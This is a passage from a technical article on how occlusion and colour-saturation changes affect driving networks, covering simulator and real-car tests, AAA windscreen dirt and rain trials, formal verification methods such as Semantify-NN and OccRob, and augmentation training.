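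Vehicle shape and free space should depend least on colour, because shadows, wheels, windows and kerbs create differences in brightness. But a red car at (180, 60, 60) has a luma of 96, so the luma blend turns its bodywork the same shade as asphalt at (96, 96, 96). The wheels and windows remain visible, but part of the outline disappears. A network that labels every pixel could then misplace the car's edge, while a detector could still find the car.

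These examples are calculations, not measured error rates. DriveBench doesn't separate fading from boosting or report results for lamps, signs and markings. Researchers have also shifted saturation in tests of steering and pixel-labelling networks, but neither task requires reading a lamp's colour. For ordinary objects, the grey-overlay results suggest that moderate fading lowers scores by a few points on many networks and by considerably more on some. There is no comparable figure for boosting, and none of these studies measures how often a network reads a faded red light as amber.

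That rate is fairly easy to measure. A tester can collect images of lit lamps by day and night, apply several fading and boosting factors with the luma blend, and count how often the network confuses each pair of colours. An average over all lamps would be misleading, because reading amber as red makes a car stop unnecessarily, while reading red as green can make it enter a junction when it should stop. To rule out a 1% rate of reading red as green at a given factor, the tester needs 299 different red lights without such an error. Repeated frames of the same light don't count separately.

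## Testing whether the vehicle still drives safely

Most of the occlusion and saturation tests described so far used stored images, so a network's mistakes did not affect the next image it received. In a car, a wrong steering command changes the car's position and therefore the next camera image. A closed-loop test includes this feedback because the network's output controls a simulated or real vehicle. In such tests, some image alterations that barely change a network's output have made a car leave the road, while others that change the output considerably have done no visible harm.

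### From recorded images to a moving car

A tester can work towards the real car in four steps:

1. Alter recorded images and compare the network's output with the correct answer, or with its output on the clean images. This is cheap enough to cover every alteration at every severity level.
2. Alter each frame in a simulator before it reaches the network, and let the network drive the simulated car.
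3. Replay a recording on the vehicle's own computer and alter it live. Nothing moves, but the tester learns whether the alteration runs fast enough.
4. Alter the live camera images while the network drives a real car, or put real dirt on the glass.

*PerturbationDrive* covers the first two steps. Its search mode varies the road's shape, the type of alteration and its severity across many 30-second simulations to find combinations that make the car fail.

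Software that alters camera images during a drive must keep up with the camera. At 30 frames per second, it has 33.3 milliseconds for each frame. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) used this limit in its simulator tests, on the assumption that the network itself needs no time. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied nearly the same limit, 33 milliseconds, to a real car. On the car's computer, cutout took 0.16 milliseconds on average and the saturation change took 1.85, both well within the limit.

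Adding simulated fog to each frame took 288 milliseconds. At 20 km/h the car would have travelled 1.6 metres before the network received the altered frame. A crash might have been due to the delay rather than the fog, so the team left fog out of the driving tests. The same type of alteration had met the limit in the simulator study, but that study timed it on images of only 320 by 240 pixels. Testers therefore need to repeat the timing at the resolution of the actual camera. They can also delay clean images by the same amount, as a control, to check that the car still drives normally.

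### One network design in two simulators

The 2025 study tested SegFormer, a transformer that labelled the pixels of computer-generated street scenes, and DAVE-2, the small steering network. In this version, DAVE-2 also controlled the throttle. The team trained one copy of DAVE-2 for the Udacity simulator and another for a simulator of Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale radio-controlled car.

Each copy drove ten roads at five severity levels, or 50 runs per alteration. A run failed if the car left its lane or had not finished after 200 seconds. With clean images, both copies completed every road. The pixel-labelling score is intersection over union averaged over the five levels, and the score at the worst level is in brackets.

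| Alteration | Pixel labelling | Udacity, runs completed | Udacity, failures | Donkey Car, runs completed | Donkey Car, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | none | 100% | none |
| Cutout | 0.64 (0.60) | 84% | 8 off road | 66% | 15 off road, 2 too slow |
| Black splatter | 0.65 (0.64) | 58% | 16 off road, 5 too slow | 66% | 14 off road, 3 too slow |
| Saturation increase | 0.65 (0.64) | 68% | 11 off road, 5 too slow | 46% | 27 too slow |
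| Saturation decrease | 0.64 (0.60) | 52% | 15 off road, 9 too slow | 88% | 6 off road |
| Greyscale | 0.66 (0.62) | 66% | 13 off road, 4 too slow | 88% | 6 off road |

Up to half the drives failed, even though these alterations barely lowered the pixel-labelling scores. This is partly because the two tests count errors differently. Intersection over union is averaged over a whole set of images, so a few bad frames hardly lower it, but one bad moment can end a drive. A 100-second run at Udacity's 20 frames per second has 2,000 frames. If each frame had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unrecoverable error, 18% of runs would fail.

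The contrast doesn't measure the effect of feedback alone, because the pixel labels and the steering came from different networks with different training images. SegFormer might have steered well through the same patches, and DAVE-2 might have done badly on stored images too.

Saturation changes caused two different kinds of failure. In Donkey Car, stronger colours never made the car leave the road. All 27 failures were timeouts, and the runs that finished took 132 seconds on average instead of 102. The network apparently responded to the unfamiliar colours by using less throttle. Stopping in a live lane is dangerous too, but a car that creeps along its lane poses a different risk from one that drives off it, and the 46% success rate does not distinguish between them.

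Raising the saturation did the most damage in Donkey Car, whereas lowering it did the most in Udacity. The paper attributes differences between the simulators to how they model a car's motion, since Udacity simulates wheel friction and Donkey Car does not. That could make one car harder to control overall, but it doesn't easily explain why opposite shifts did the most damage. The colours in each simulated world, and what each copy of the network learned from them, seem a likelier cause.

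In Udacity, partly reducing saturation led to 24 failures, versus 17 for full greyscale. The saturation change works in HSV, so fading a colour also brightens it, and the extra brightness may have caused some of the failures. With only ten roads, though, the difference could be due to chance.

The car sometimes drove poorly even in runs it completed. The study measured how unsteadily the car held its position in the lane, and without image changes the figure was below 3% in both simulators. Under cutout it rose to 12% in Udacity and 15% in Donkey Car, counting only completed runs. With reduced saturation it rose to 18% in Udacity. A passenger would notice this much weaving, but the success rate doesn't measure it.

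### A Volkswagen Passat on a public street

In July 2026 Lambertenghi and colleagues reported the same kind of test on a full-size car, a Volkswagen Passat. They altered camera images in about 40 ways and lidar data in 31. A network modelled on DAVE-2 steered using the camera, and a separate system drove using lidar. The steering network was trained on 292,000 images from 150 drives along one 450-metre urban street. The street has three curves, no lane markings, and cars parked partly in the lane.

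For the first step, the team altered a 128-second recording from this street and compared the steering output with the output on the clean images. The error is the mean squared difference in steering-wheel angle, in radians. For the camera drives, the car followed part of the same street at a fixed 20 km/h. The team started each alteration at severity 5 and moved down a level only after a failure.

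| Alteration | Average error on recorded images | Highest level completed | Failures above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False colours | 1.76 | 2 | collisions at 3, 4 and 5 |
| Cutout | 1.62 | 2 | understeer at 3, erratic start at 4 and 5 |
| Histogram equalisation (stronger contrast) | 0.65 | 5 | none |
| Black splatter | 0.59 | 3 | erratic start at 4 and 5 |
| Pasted objects | 0.25 | 2 | oversteer at 3, 4 and 5 |
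| Greyscale | 0.12 | 5 | none |
| Saturation | 0.10 | 5 (probably) | none listed |
| High-pass filter (keeps mainly edges) | 0.10 | 4 | collision at 5 |

With cutout at severity 3, the car steered too little in a bend and drifted outwards. At severities 4 and 5, the steering command swung so violently at the start that the team could not begin the run. Dirt on a lens should not cause such swings. A stationary car's camera records nearly the same picture in every frame, so a fixed patch should produce a nearly constant steering command, even if it is the wrong one. The swings suggest that the rectangles changed position from frame to frame. If so, the two worst results reflect flicker more than a dirty lens, and a tester should repeat them with a patch that stays in place.

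The results list no type of failure for saturation. The car most likely completed the route at the highest level, since testing began there. The paper doesn't state whether the colours became stronger or weaker, but the car also completed the route in greyscale, so this network can follow the street without colour. False-colour distortions, which swap, invert or average the colour channels, caused collisions from severity 3. This fits the tests on ordinary photographs, where tints did more harm than fading.

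The route had no junctions or painted lines, so the car never had to recognise a traffic light or distinguish yellow markings from white ones. Its good result with altered saturation therefore doesn't cover the tasks for which colour matters most. The network also controlled only the steering, while the speed was held separately, so the car could not have slowed to a halt as the simulated cars did.

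### How well recorded images predicted the failures

The Passat study used the same steering network for the recordings and the drives, so it is better evidence than the simulator study about the gap between them. Lambertenghi and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the error on recorded images and the failure rate on the road. This correlation is 1 when both measures rank the alterations in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. They found a value of 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.64. A tester could use recorded images to choose which alterations to try first on the road, but could not rely on them to decide which ones are safe to skip.

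The team also compared the five worst combinations of alteration and severity on each measure and found no overlap. This is less damning than it sounds, because the results give one outcome per severity level and more than 30 combinations ended in failure, so many of them probably tied for the worst failure rate. The selection of the worst five may then depend on how the ties were broken. The four alterations with the highest average error on recordings, including cutout, all caused failures at severities 3, 4 and 5.

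Rows further down the table show clearer mismatches between steering error on recorded images and failures while driving. Pasted objects changed the steering on recorded images much less than histogram equalisation did. Yet pasted objects made the car fail from severity 3, while histogram equalisation caused no failure even at severity 5. Saturation and the high-pass filter had the same average error of 0.10, but the filter led to a collision after the car had covered 96% of the route.

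Real mud and raindrops on the windscreen impaired driving more than some simulated versions did. With mud, the original network failed all three attempts at the full street, after 43% to 60% of the distance. It oversteered twice and had one collision. It also failed all three attempts with real raindrops, although it had completed the shorter route with simulated raindrops at severity 5. The longer route and different days may explain part of this, but the network completed the full street in all three attempts with a clean windscreen. Another likely reason is that real drops and mud, unlike the software's alterations, can also affect exposure and white balance. A retrained version completed every run, including those with mud and raindrops.

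### Production cars with dirty and wet windscreens

Unlike these research vehicles, many cars on sale combine a camera with radar. AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) tested four 2020 models on closed roads at a speedway in California: a Buick Enclave, a Hyundai Santa Fe, a Toyota RAV4 and a Volkswagen Tiguan. The lane-keeping tests included all four, but the braking results exclude the Tiguan because it turned out to brake by radar alone.

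To dirty the windscreens identically each time, the testers built a stamp from a six-inch square plate with a random pattern of raised spots. They dipped it in a concentrated mixture of dirt and insect particles and pressed it onto the glass in front of the camera. For rain, a nozzle sprayed one litre of water per minute over the windscreen while the wipers ran. Over about one square metre of glass, that equals very heavy rain of roughly 60 millimetres an hour. The road stayed dry, so poor tyre grip can't explain the results.

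In the braking test, each car approached a stationary dummy car, and the driver did not intervene. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision.

| Windscreen | 25 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Stamped dirt | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Simulated rain | 2 of 10 | 4 of 12 |

AAA reports collision rates in rain of 17% at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. The 25 mph figure is 2 collisions in 12 planned runs, but the testers stopped after the RAV4 had hit the dummy twice, so the rate among the runs they drove was 20%. At 35 mph, 17% of runs with a clean windscreen also ended in a collision, probably because this speed is close to the limit of what the systems can manage. The difference at 35 mph, four collisions in 12 runs in rain against two in 12 with a clean windscreen, is weak evidence that rain made the group as a whole perform worse.

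The evidence is much stronger for the RAV4, which had five of the six collisions in rain and none with a clean windscreen. At 25 mph with a clean windscreen, it warned the driver about 76 feet from the dummy, began to brake at 58 feet and stopped about two feet short. In the first rainy run, it warned and began to brake at the usual distances but still hit the dummy at 11.7 mph. In the second, it again warned on time but didn't begin to brake until 24 feet. In one rainy run at 35 mph, it warned and braked at normal distances but hit the dummy at 22.1 mph.

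The system had therefore detected the dummy as early as usual each time. It may then have stopped detecting the dummy and eased off the brakes, although AAA doesn't identify a cause. A test on recorded images that measured only the distance of first detection would have found no problem. For emergency braking, a tester should also measure whether the network keeps detecting the obstacle until the car has stopped.

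The result for dirt is reassuring only within narrow limits. Twenty-four runs without a collision can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 12%, even if the runs were independent. The radar stayed clean and may have been the main reason the car avoided collisions. The stamp also left gaps between its spots, and small spots on a windscreen tend to dim the scene behind them rather than hide it. AAA did not test a denser pattern and warns that one could change the results. The result may also not apply to a splash that covers most of the camera's view, or to dirt on an outside camera.

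Lane keeping relies on the camera, since radar can't detect painted lines. The cars drove at 45 mph while the driver held the wheel lightly. With dirt stamped on the windscreen, the Enclave and the RAV4 each left the lane in one of four runs, but the RAV4 had also done so once with a clean windscreen. In simulated rain, the cars crossed a lane marking in 11 of 16 runs, and the Tiguan left the lane in all four of its runs. The same water would not have affected the Tiguan's emergency braking, so a wet windscreen can make one function unsafe while another remains safe.

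### Why the studies disagree

Cutout stopped the Passat at a medium severity and caused up to a third of the drives to fail in a simulator, while the dirt in AAA's test had little effect. Saturation changes ended about half the drives in one simulator or the other, but apparently none on the street. Several differences between the studies could explain these results without any of the studies being wrong.

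One is how errors combine over time. Suppose a car's front wheels point in slightly the wrong direction by an angle e, in radians. If nothing corrects the error, then after a distance x the car is off its path by about

y = e·x² / 2L

where L is the distance between the front and rear axles. With L = 2.8 metres, a constant error of one degree moves the car 0.3 metres sideways after 10 metres and 1.2 metres after 20, which is enough to hit a parked car. If the error is one degree to the left in one frame and one degree to the right in the next, the car stays almost on its path. Both cases have the same mean squared error on recorded images.

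Feedback can also help, because the camera's view of the lane changes as the car drifts, and a good network responds by steering back. The danger is greatest when the car drifts to a position rarely included in the training images, because the network's errors may then grow. A large error on recorded images can therefore be harmless, while a small one can start a drift from which the network doesn't recover.

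Larger and newer networks show a similar gap, at least with unaltered images. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for networks that plan a car's path. For seven of them, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with the driving score in a simulator, where −1 would be a perfect link. Another score from recorded scenes is based on whether the planned path would cause a collision or leave the drivable area, and on how much progress the car would make. For eight networks, its correlation with the driving score was 0.90. So part of the gap comes from what testers choose to measure on recordings. A tester who can run only a few drives could apply this kind of check to the paths a network plans when mud covers part of the image, although the 0.90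 may not hold for altered images.

The networks and routes differ as well. DAVE-2 is very small by current standards and processes one frame at a time, so it can't use earlier frames to work out what a patch is hiding. The Passat's network was also trained on only one street, which could help it through a familiar bend or make it fail when that bend looks different. Failures on the street clustered in a few places, mainly at the start and around the middle of the route. A route with gentler bends might have produced fewer failures under the same patches.

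Simulators also bias results. *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which networks that steer directly from images looked worse in simulation than on the road, while systems with separate perception and planning looked better in simulation than they were. The saturation results fit this pattern, but comparing 52% or 46% with one completed drive is too rough to confirm it.

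The severity levels are not comparable either, because both steering studies used levels that people had set by eye. Severity 3 therefore does not represent the same amount of real-world disturbance for cutout as for saturation, and the finding that cutout does more harm holds only for these settings. AAA's dirt cannot be placed on either scale.

### Scoring the drive

A closed-loop test also needs a sensible definition of failure. A common driving score in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other violations. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested seven driving systems. One scenario was a corridor that two parked cars made too narrow to pass. One system drove through anyway, touching the cars, and scored 52.2 on average, while the systems that correctly stopped scored between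 37.8 and 40.6.

When dirt blocks too much of the camera's view, slowing down or stopping may be the best response. A score that rewards distance travelled would rank a car that does this below one that carries on as normal. Testers should record collisions, lane departures, late arrivals and deliberate stops separately, and decide in advance which stops are correct.

The test software may also hide how much occlusion or a colour shift harms the driving. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that the default controller in Bench2Drive, a leading benchmark built on CARLA, can replace a network's own steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. That point doesn't come from the camera, so a car could follow the road even with most of its view blocked. A tester can check for this by sending the network a black image. If the car still follows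 the bends, the test isn't measuring what the camera contributes.

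## Proving that no patch or saturation shift in a range changes the output

A network that handles saturation factors of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 could still fail at 0.5, and adding test points still leaves untested values between them. Formal verification instead calculates limits on the network's output across the whole range. The main published proofs for occlusion and saturation concern small classifiers, including some for traffic signs, which are much simpler than a network that processes a full camera image.

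### Sampling, sound verifiers and complete verifiers

Sampling can find an image on which a network fails, but it can't prove that no such image exists. A verifier is software that attempts that proof. It is sound if it never reports a false claim as proved, and complete if it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown".

Verifiers can reach different results on the same network, often because they treat ReLUs differently. A ReLU is a unit that passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs 0 for a negative one. Bound propagation, a fast but incomplete method, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and carries upper and lower limits from layer to layer. If a unit's input can lie between −1 and 3, the upper line rises from an output of 0 at −1 to an output of 3 at 3. At an input of 0, it therefore allows an output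 of up to 0.75, although the true output is 0. This slack builds up over the layers and can make a safe network look unsafe. A complete verifier can split each ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case, which removes the slack, but each split can double the work.

Some changes need no such methods because a computer can try them all. A black square 215 pixels wide covers 5% of an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels and has 539,396 possible positions if its edges line up with the pixels. Testing every position would take about 90 minutes at 10 milliseconds per image and would show whether that square can change the output for that image, however large the network.

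Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) handle occlusion this way in Semantify-NN, the tool they present in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*. On a small traffic-sign classifier, the check took 0.14 seconds on average. They argue that testing every value of a continuous change such as saturation is impossible. For example, rotating an image from 0° to 90° in a million steps could still miss a failure between 30° and 30.00009°.

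That argument assumes the network receives unrounded numbers. With 8-bit images, nearly equal saturation factors produce the same picture. A 32 by 32 pixel image has 3,072 channel values, and each can change at most 255 times as the factor rises, so there are at most about 783,000 different pictures to test. For a nuScenes frame the limit is about 1.1 billion, which makes a proof over the whole range much more attractive than testing every picture.

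### Saturation as a single number

Semantify-NN turns the saturation change into extra layers in front of the network. It uses HSL, a relative of HSV in which lightness l is the average of a pixel's largest and smallest channels. For a given image, it works as follows:

1. It calculates the lightness l and saturation s of every pixel. These are now constants.
2. It adds the same shift ε to every pixel's saturation and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Two ReLUs can do this: s' = ReLU(s + ε) − ReLU(s + ε − 1).
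3. It converts each channel c back with c' = l + s'·(c − l)/s.
4. It connects these layers to the original network. The combined network has one input, ε, and an ordinary verifier can look for the largest range of ε in which the predicted class stays the same.

The red jacket pixel (200, 60, 40) has a lightness of 120 and an HSL saturation of 0.67. A saturation shift of −0.33 changes the pixel to (160, 90, 80).

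The shift is added to each pixel's saturation, so it doesn't correspond to one saturation factor. A shift of −0.33 halves the jacket's saturation but removes all colour from the stone-coloured wall at (120, 110, 100), whose saturation is only 0.09. A positive shift would visibly tint nearly grey asphalt. A tester who prefers the luma blend could build a simpler layer, because each channel then changes linearly with the factor and needs ReLUs only for clipping.

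### Why separate limits for each pixel are much looser

Older verifiers take a range for each pixel value and let all the values vary independently. To use one for saturation, a tester would work out how far each channel can move and give the verifier those ranges. But those ranges also include images that no saturation shift could produce.

Suppose two neighbouring jacket pixels are both (200, 60, 40) and the saturation shift can be anywhere from −0.33 to 0. Their red values fall together from 200 to 160, so the difference between them is always 0. If the verifier treats their ranges separately, it has to allow for one pixel being at 200 while the other is at 160, which would be an edge of 40 steps in the middle of a plain jacket. A small colour image has thousands of values that can be mismatched in this way.

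Mohapatra and colleagues measured the effect on 200 random test images per network. One network recognised German traffic signs, and the others in the table were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday pictures. The figures are the average saturation shift, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the verifier could prove harmless. The last column gives the smallest harmful shift that a search found.

| Network | Same limit for all pixels | Own limit for each pixel | One shared number | Shared number, range split | Harmful shift found |
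|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, 4 layers of 256 units | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 units | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |

For the sign network, the proved range was 19 times as wide with one number shared by all pixels as with a separate limit for each pixel. Splitting the range into pieces and proving each one separately widened the proved range further, because the lines that bound each ReLU fit it more closely over a shorter range. The true limit for this network must lie between 0.435 and 0.444 on average, so a better verifier could widen the proved range only slightly.

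The proved ranges may be too wide for a safety case. The tests used "random targeted attacks", which usually means that each proof rules out a switch to one randomly chosen wrong class. A smaller shift might still change the output to a different wrong class. The paper gives run times for occlusion and for moving the image sideways or up and down, but not for saturation.

### A rectangle as a constraint problem

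Trying every position fails once a patch can lie between pixels. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, solve this with extra layers whose inputs include the patch's position, width and height:

1. The first two layers calculate how fully the patch covers each row and each column, from 0 to 1.
2. The third layer adds the row's value to the column's, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0. This gives each pixel's coverage, m.
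3. The fourth layer changes each pixel value x to x + m·(ζ − x), where ζ is the patch's colour.

The last step is the same blend that dirt simulations use, with m as the opacity. In the paper's example, the image has two rows, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.72), and the patch is one black pixel. When the patch is exactly on the top right pixel, it changes that pixel from 0.6 to 0. If it moves down by half a pixel, it covers half of each right-hand pixel, and their values become 0.3 and 0.36.

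The rule is less accurate at corners. If the same patch moves half a pixel down and half a pixel sideways, it should cover a quarter of each of four pixels. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 for each, so the patch disappears. With larger patches the error affects only the corner pixels, but the proof still covers the shape the formula produces, not a true rectangle.

Each proof covers a patch of one fixed size at any position in the image. If the patch is a single colour, that colour is built into the layers, so each colour needs its own proof. In the more general version, every colour value under the patch can independently rise or fall by up to a limit ε, which adds 75 inputs for a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) also finds that using a single colour is a key part of what makes the problem easier, though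 for networks with heavily simplified weights.

OccRob then adds the condition that some other class scores higher than the original one, and passes all the conditions to an existing solver, Marabou. If the solver finds values that meet them, those values describe a patch that fools the network. If no such values exist, the network is proved robust for that image. The method is sound and complete, but Guo and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They save time by dividing the positions into blocks and checking the most likely wrong class first.

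The sign networks in their tests sorted colour images of 32 by 32 pixels into seven classes, with 79% to 83% accuracy. The table shows the number of signs for which each network's classification was proved to stay the same wherever the patch was, and the average time per successful proof on a 32-core computer. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Patch and limit ε | 70 ReLUs | 343 ReLUs | 1,300 ReLUs |
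|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 pixels, 0.1 | 17 of 23, 72 s | 13 of 21, 109 s | 12 of 22, 173 s |
| 2 by 2 pixels, 0.4 | 9 of 23, 84 s | 7 of 21, 115 s | 10 of 22, 211 s |
| 5 by 5 pixels, 0.1 | 10 of 23, 88 s | 9 of 21, 128 s | 9 of 22, 182 s |
| 5 by 5 pixels, 0.4 | 0 of 23 | 2 of 21, 169 s | 1 of 22, 300 s |

A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers only 2.4% of the image, but with the larger limit, almost every sign had a patch position and pattern that changed the output. Finding one took 18 to 49 seconds on average. These are worst-case patterns, so ordinary dirt of the same size would change the output less often.

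In practice, even a complete method can run out of time before it reaches an answer. Guo and colleagues stopped each part of a proof after 60 seconds. With single-colour patches on the largest sign network, 7% of the parts timed out, compared with about 97% without the extra layers.

### How large a driving network can be

The number of ReLUs limits OccRob's proofs more than the number of weights does. Its largest sign network has about 1.4 million weights but only 1,300 ReLUs. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) verified steering networks, one of which has 101,888 ReLUs, 78 times as many. This network has almost as many ReLUs as the DAVE-2-type network it learned to imitate.

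Their proofs concern fog, night and low sun in the CARLA simulator. At each point on a route, they took a clear image and one in the bad condition from the same position, then blended them with a strength from 0 to 1. They used bound propagation to calculate an upper bound on how far the steering could move at any strength. They averaged this bound over the route and compared it with the steady steering error that would take the car out of its lane. For 133 positions on one road, this took a few minutes on a single graphics processor.

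Checking only the strongest condition can miss larger errors at intermediate strengths. For a network trained in clear weather, the calculated average steering error was 0.69 times the limit in full fog but 1.01 times the limit at 41% strength. With low sun, it was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times the limit at 60%.

Ghalan and colleagues use these peaks to explain why the simulated car left its lane in both conditions. That explanation is doubtful because the simulation applied each condition at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit. Averaging may have hidden opposite errors in different bends, and a car that drifts also sees images from positions the proof didn't cover. Nobody has yet tested the car at the intermediate strengths.

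The same blend could describe both partial occlusion and saturation shifts. Mixing an image with its own greyscale version is exactly the luma blend, for factors from 1 down to 0. Mixing it with a copy that has mud pasted on varies the mud's opacity. Each change would need one number per image, so the method might work on steering networks of this size. Ghalan and colleagues have not tried either, although they plan to add dust.

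Object detectors are even harder to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that includes a cut-down YOLO with an input of 52 by 52 pixels. A nuScenes image has more than 500 times as many pixels. The contest's largest traffic-sign network has 1.78 million parameters and takes images of 64 by 64 pixels. Both tasks involve small, independent changes to pixel values, not patches or saturation shifts.

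*ROSAR* (2024), a paper on sonar images, calls verification infeasible in most cases for full-size detectors such as YOLOX. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) similarly concludes that, for networks that label high-resolution images, formal methods either take too long or give limits too wide to be useful.

### What a certificate is worth to an assessor

A certificate covers every setting in the range, including those between test points, but only for the images that the tester checked. Another sign, or the same sign from a different angle, needs its own proof. An assessor can combine these proofs with statistical sampling to estimate how many other signs would lack one. If 299 independently chosen signs all have a proof for a given saturation range, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of signs chosen the same way would lack one.

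The certificate also shows only that the output stays the same within the certified range. If the network misclassifies a sign in the original image, it will misclassify that sign in the same way under every patch or saturation shift in the range.

A proof for black rectangles doesn't cover the soft shadow of a real speck on the windscreen. OccRob's more general version can cover some of these shadows, because it allows any pattern inside the rectangle as long as no value changes by more than ε. With a gamma of 2.2, a speck that blocks 44% of the light lowers stored pixel values by at most about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a proof with an ε of 0.25 would cover it. But the whole shadow has to fit inside the rectangle and nothing outside may change, so the proof no longer applies if the speck also makes the camera adjust its exposure or white balance.

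Verifiers can be wrong too. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 contest gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and gave 3,164 correct results. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but a car's chip rounds its calculations. Ladner and colleagues note that results very close to the limit can depend on the software that runs the network. An assessor should therefore ask for a second verifier's result and some margin from the limit, and check that the proof is for the version of the network installed in the car.

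For now, the most promising candidate for such a proof may be a small network that classifies the colour of a traffic light from a cropped image. Its input is about as small as those in the published proofs. For each cropped image of a red light, a tester could try to prove that no saturation factor between 0.4 and 1.3 makes the network classify the light as green.

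## Training networks to tolerate both changes

Engineers who want a network to cope with dirt or faded colours usually use augmentation, which means training it on altered copies of images as well as the originals. Each copy normally keeps the label of its original, so the network learns to ignore the alteration. This works well only if the altered image still contains what the label describes.

### What each method teaches

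Cutout training erases a random rectangle from each image. If the rectangle covers a pedestrian's legs, a detector has to find the pedestrian by the head and shoulders, so it learns not to depend on one part of the body. If the rectangle covers the whole pedestrian and the label stays, the detector learns to report people who aren't visible. If the label is deleted, the detector learns to treat a rectangle as empty road. Marking fully hidden objects as "ignore" avoids both problems. For a network that uses earlier frames, the label can stay if the pedestrian was visible a moment before, but the rectangle should then stay in the same place throughout the clip, as dried mud on a lens would.

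Random colour changes make a network rely more on shape and brightness. That suits a vehicle detector but can ruin a traffic-light classifier. A red lamp at (250, 60, 50) and an amber one at (250, 170, 50) are 33° apart on the colour circle. A 36° hue rotation in PyTorch turns the red lamp into (250, 180, 50), which looks amber but still has the label "red". Random greyscale removes the hue, so the network has to infer the colour from brightness or position. If one network does both jobs, the training software can omit the lamp labels from strongly recoloured images.

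AugMix, a widely used method for mixing corruptions, applies several short chains of random operations to copies of an image and blends the results with the original. This trains the network on many combinations, but blending weakens each one, so an opaque patch would become faint.

Camera dropout blanks a whole camera in some training samples, which teaches the network to use overlapping cameras, earlier frames or lidar. Blanking each of six cameras independently in 5% of samples leaves 26% of samples with at least one camera missing. Camera dropout can also remove the evidence for a label while keeping the label. If only the front camera sees a red light, blanking that camera but keeping the command to stop teaches the network to guess when to stop.

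*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the label's influence where the image has lost information. Its software adds eight kinds of camera fault, including mud-like blotches, colour shifts and blackouts, and records how badly each pixel is damaged as a value M from 0 to 1. Training multiplies the penalty for a wrong output at that pixel by 1 − M, so the network isn't forced to predict what lies behind opaque mud. The network also learns to output higher uncertainty there, and a later stage gives the damaged area less weight.

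On 36 simulated routes with a faulty camera and a clean lidar, this network averaged a driving score of 42.6, compared with 32.1 for TransFuser, an older design with the same image encoders. The two networks also combine their sensors differently, so the gain doesn't come from augmentation alone. A network that used only lidar often ran red lights.

The method is less suited to colour shifts. Mud-like occlusion raised the network's uncertainty to 11.8 times its clean value, but colour shifts raised it to only 1.1 times. This is partly by design, because the software rated even the stronger colour shifts as 11% damage. For the pixel labels, the training target at that rating is e^(3 × 0.11), or about 1.4 times the clean uncertainty. The damage rating doesn't capture whether a colour shift makes a label wrong, as when a hue shift turns a red lamp amber but may leave the picture nearly intact.

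### Training on the most harmful level

In an older experiment, reported in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues chose the strength of each alteration according to the harm it did. The experiment covered blur, noise, lens distortion, the red, green and blue channels, and hue, saturation and brightness in HSV, but not occlusion.

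To compare such different factors, the team used the Fréchet Inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features that a standard image network extracts. They defined sensitivity as the change in steering accuracy per unit of this distance. Steering was most sensitive to brightness and least sensitive to blur and noise. For each factor, they kept five levels, or five in each direction for the colour channels, and spaced them more closely where accuracy changed fastest. Training then ran as follows:

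1. For each factor, find the level at which the current network has the lowest accuracy on validation images.
2. Combine the nine altered datasets chosen this way with the clean one and train on all of them.
3. Repeat both steps, since the most harmful levels may have changed.
4. Finish with training on clean images only, and stop if overall accuracy on clean and altered images starts to fall.

The table gives steering accuracy in percent on a dataset of about 10,000 images. Accuracy is the share of predictions within a given angle of the correct one, averaged over six limits from 1.5 to 75. The widest limits are so lenient that even a very inaccurate network scores about 40%. The last three rows are averages over five levels of corruptions not used in training.

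| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on the worst levels |
|---|---|---|
| All colour removed in HSV | 58.4 | 88.9 |
| Saturation halved in HSV | 72.6 | 90.4 |
| Saturation moved halfway to the maximum | 61.6 | 90.7 |
| Every pixel at maximum saturation | 53.2 | 86.9 |
| Snow | 55.8 | 81.4 |
| Fog | 53.0 | 66.4 |
| JPEG compression | 86.3 | 90.0 |

The gains on saturation shifts are large, but the network was tested at the same saturation levels used in training. The saturation increases were also far from realistic. Moving saturation halfway to the maximum turns a nearly grey road pixel of (150, 149, 151) into a purple of about (113, 75, 151). The network could tolerate this because following a road hardly requires colour.

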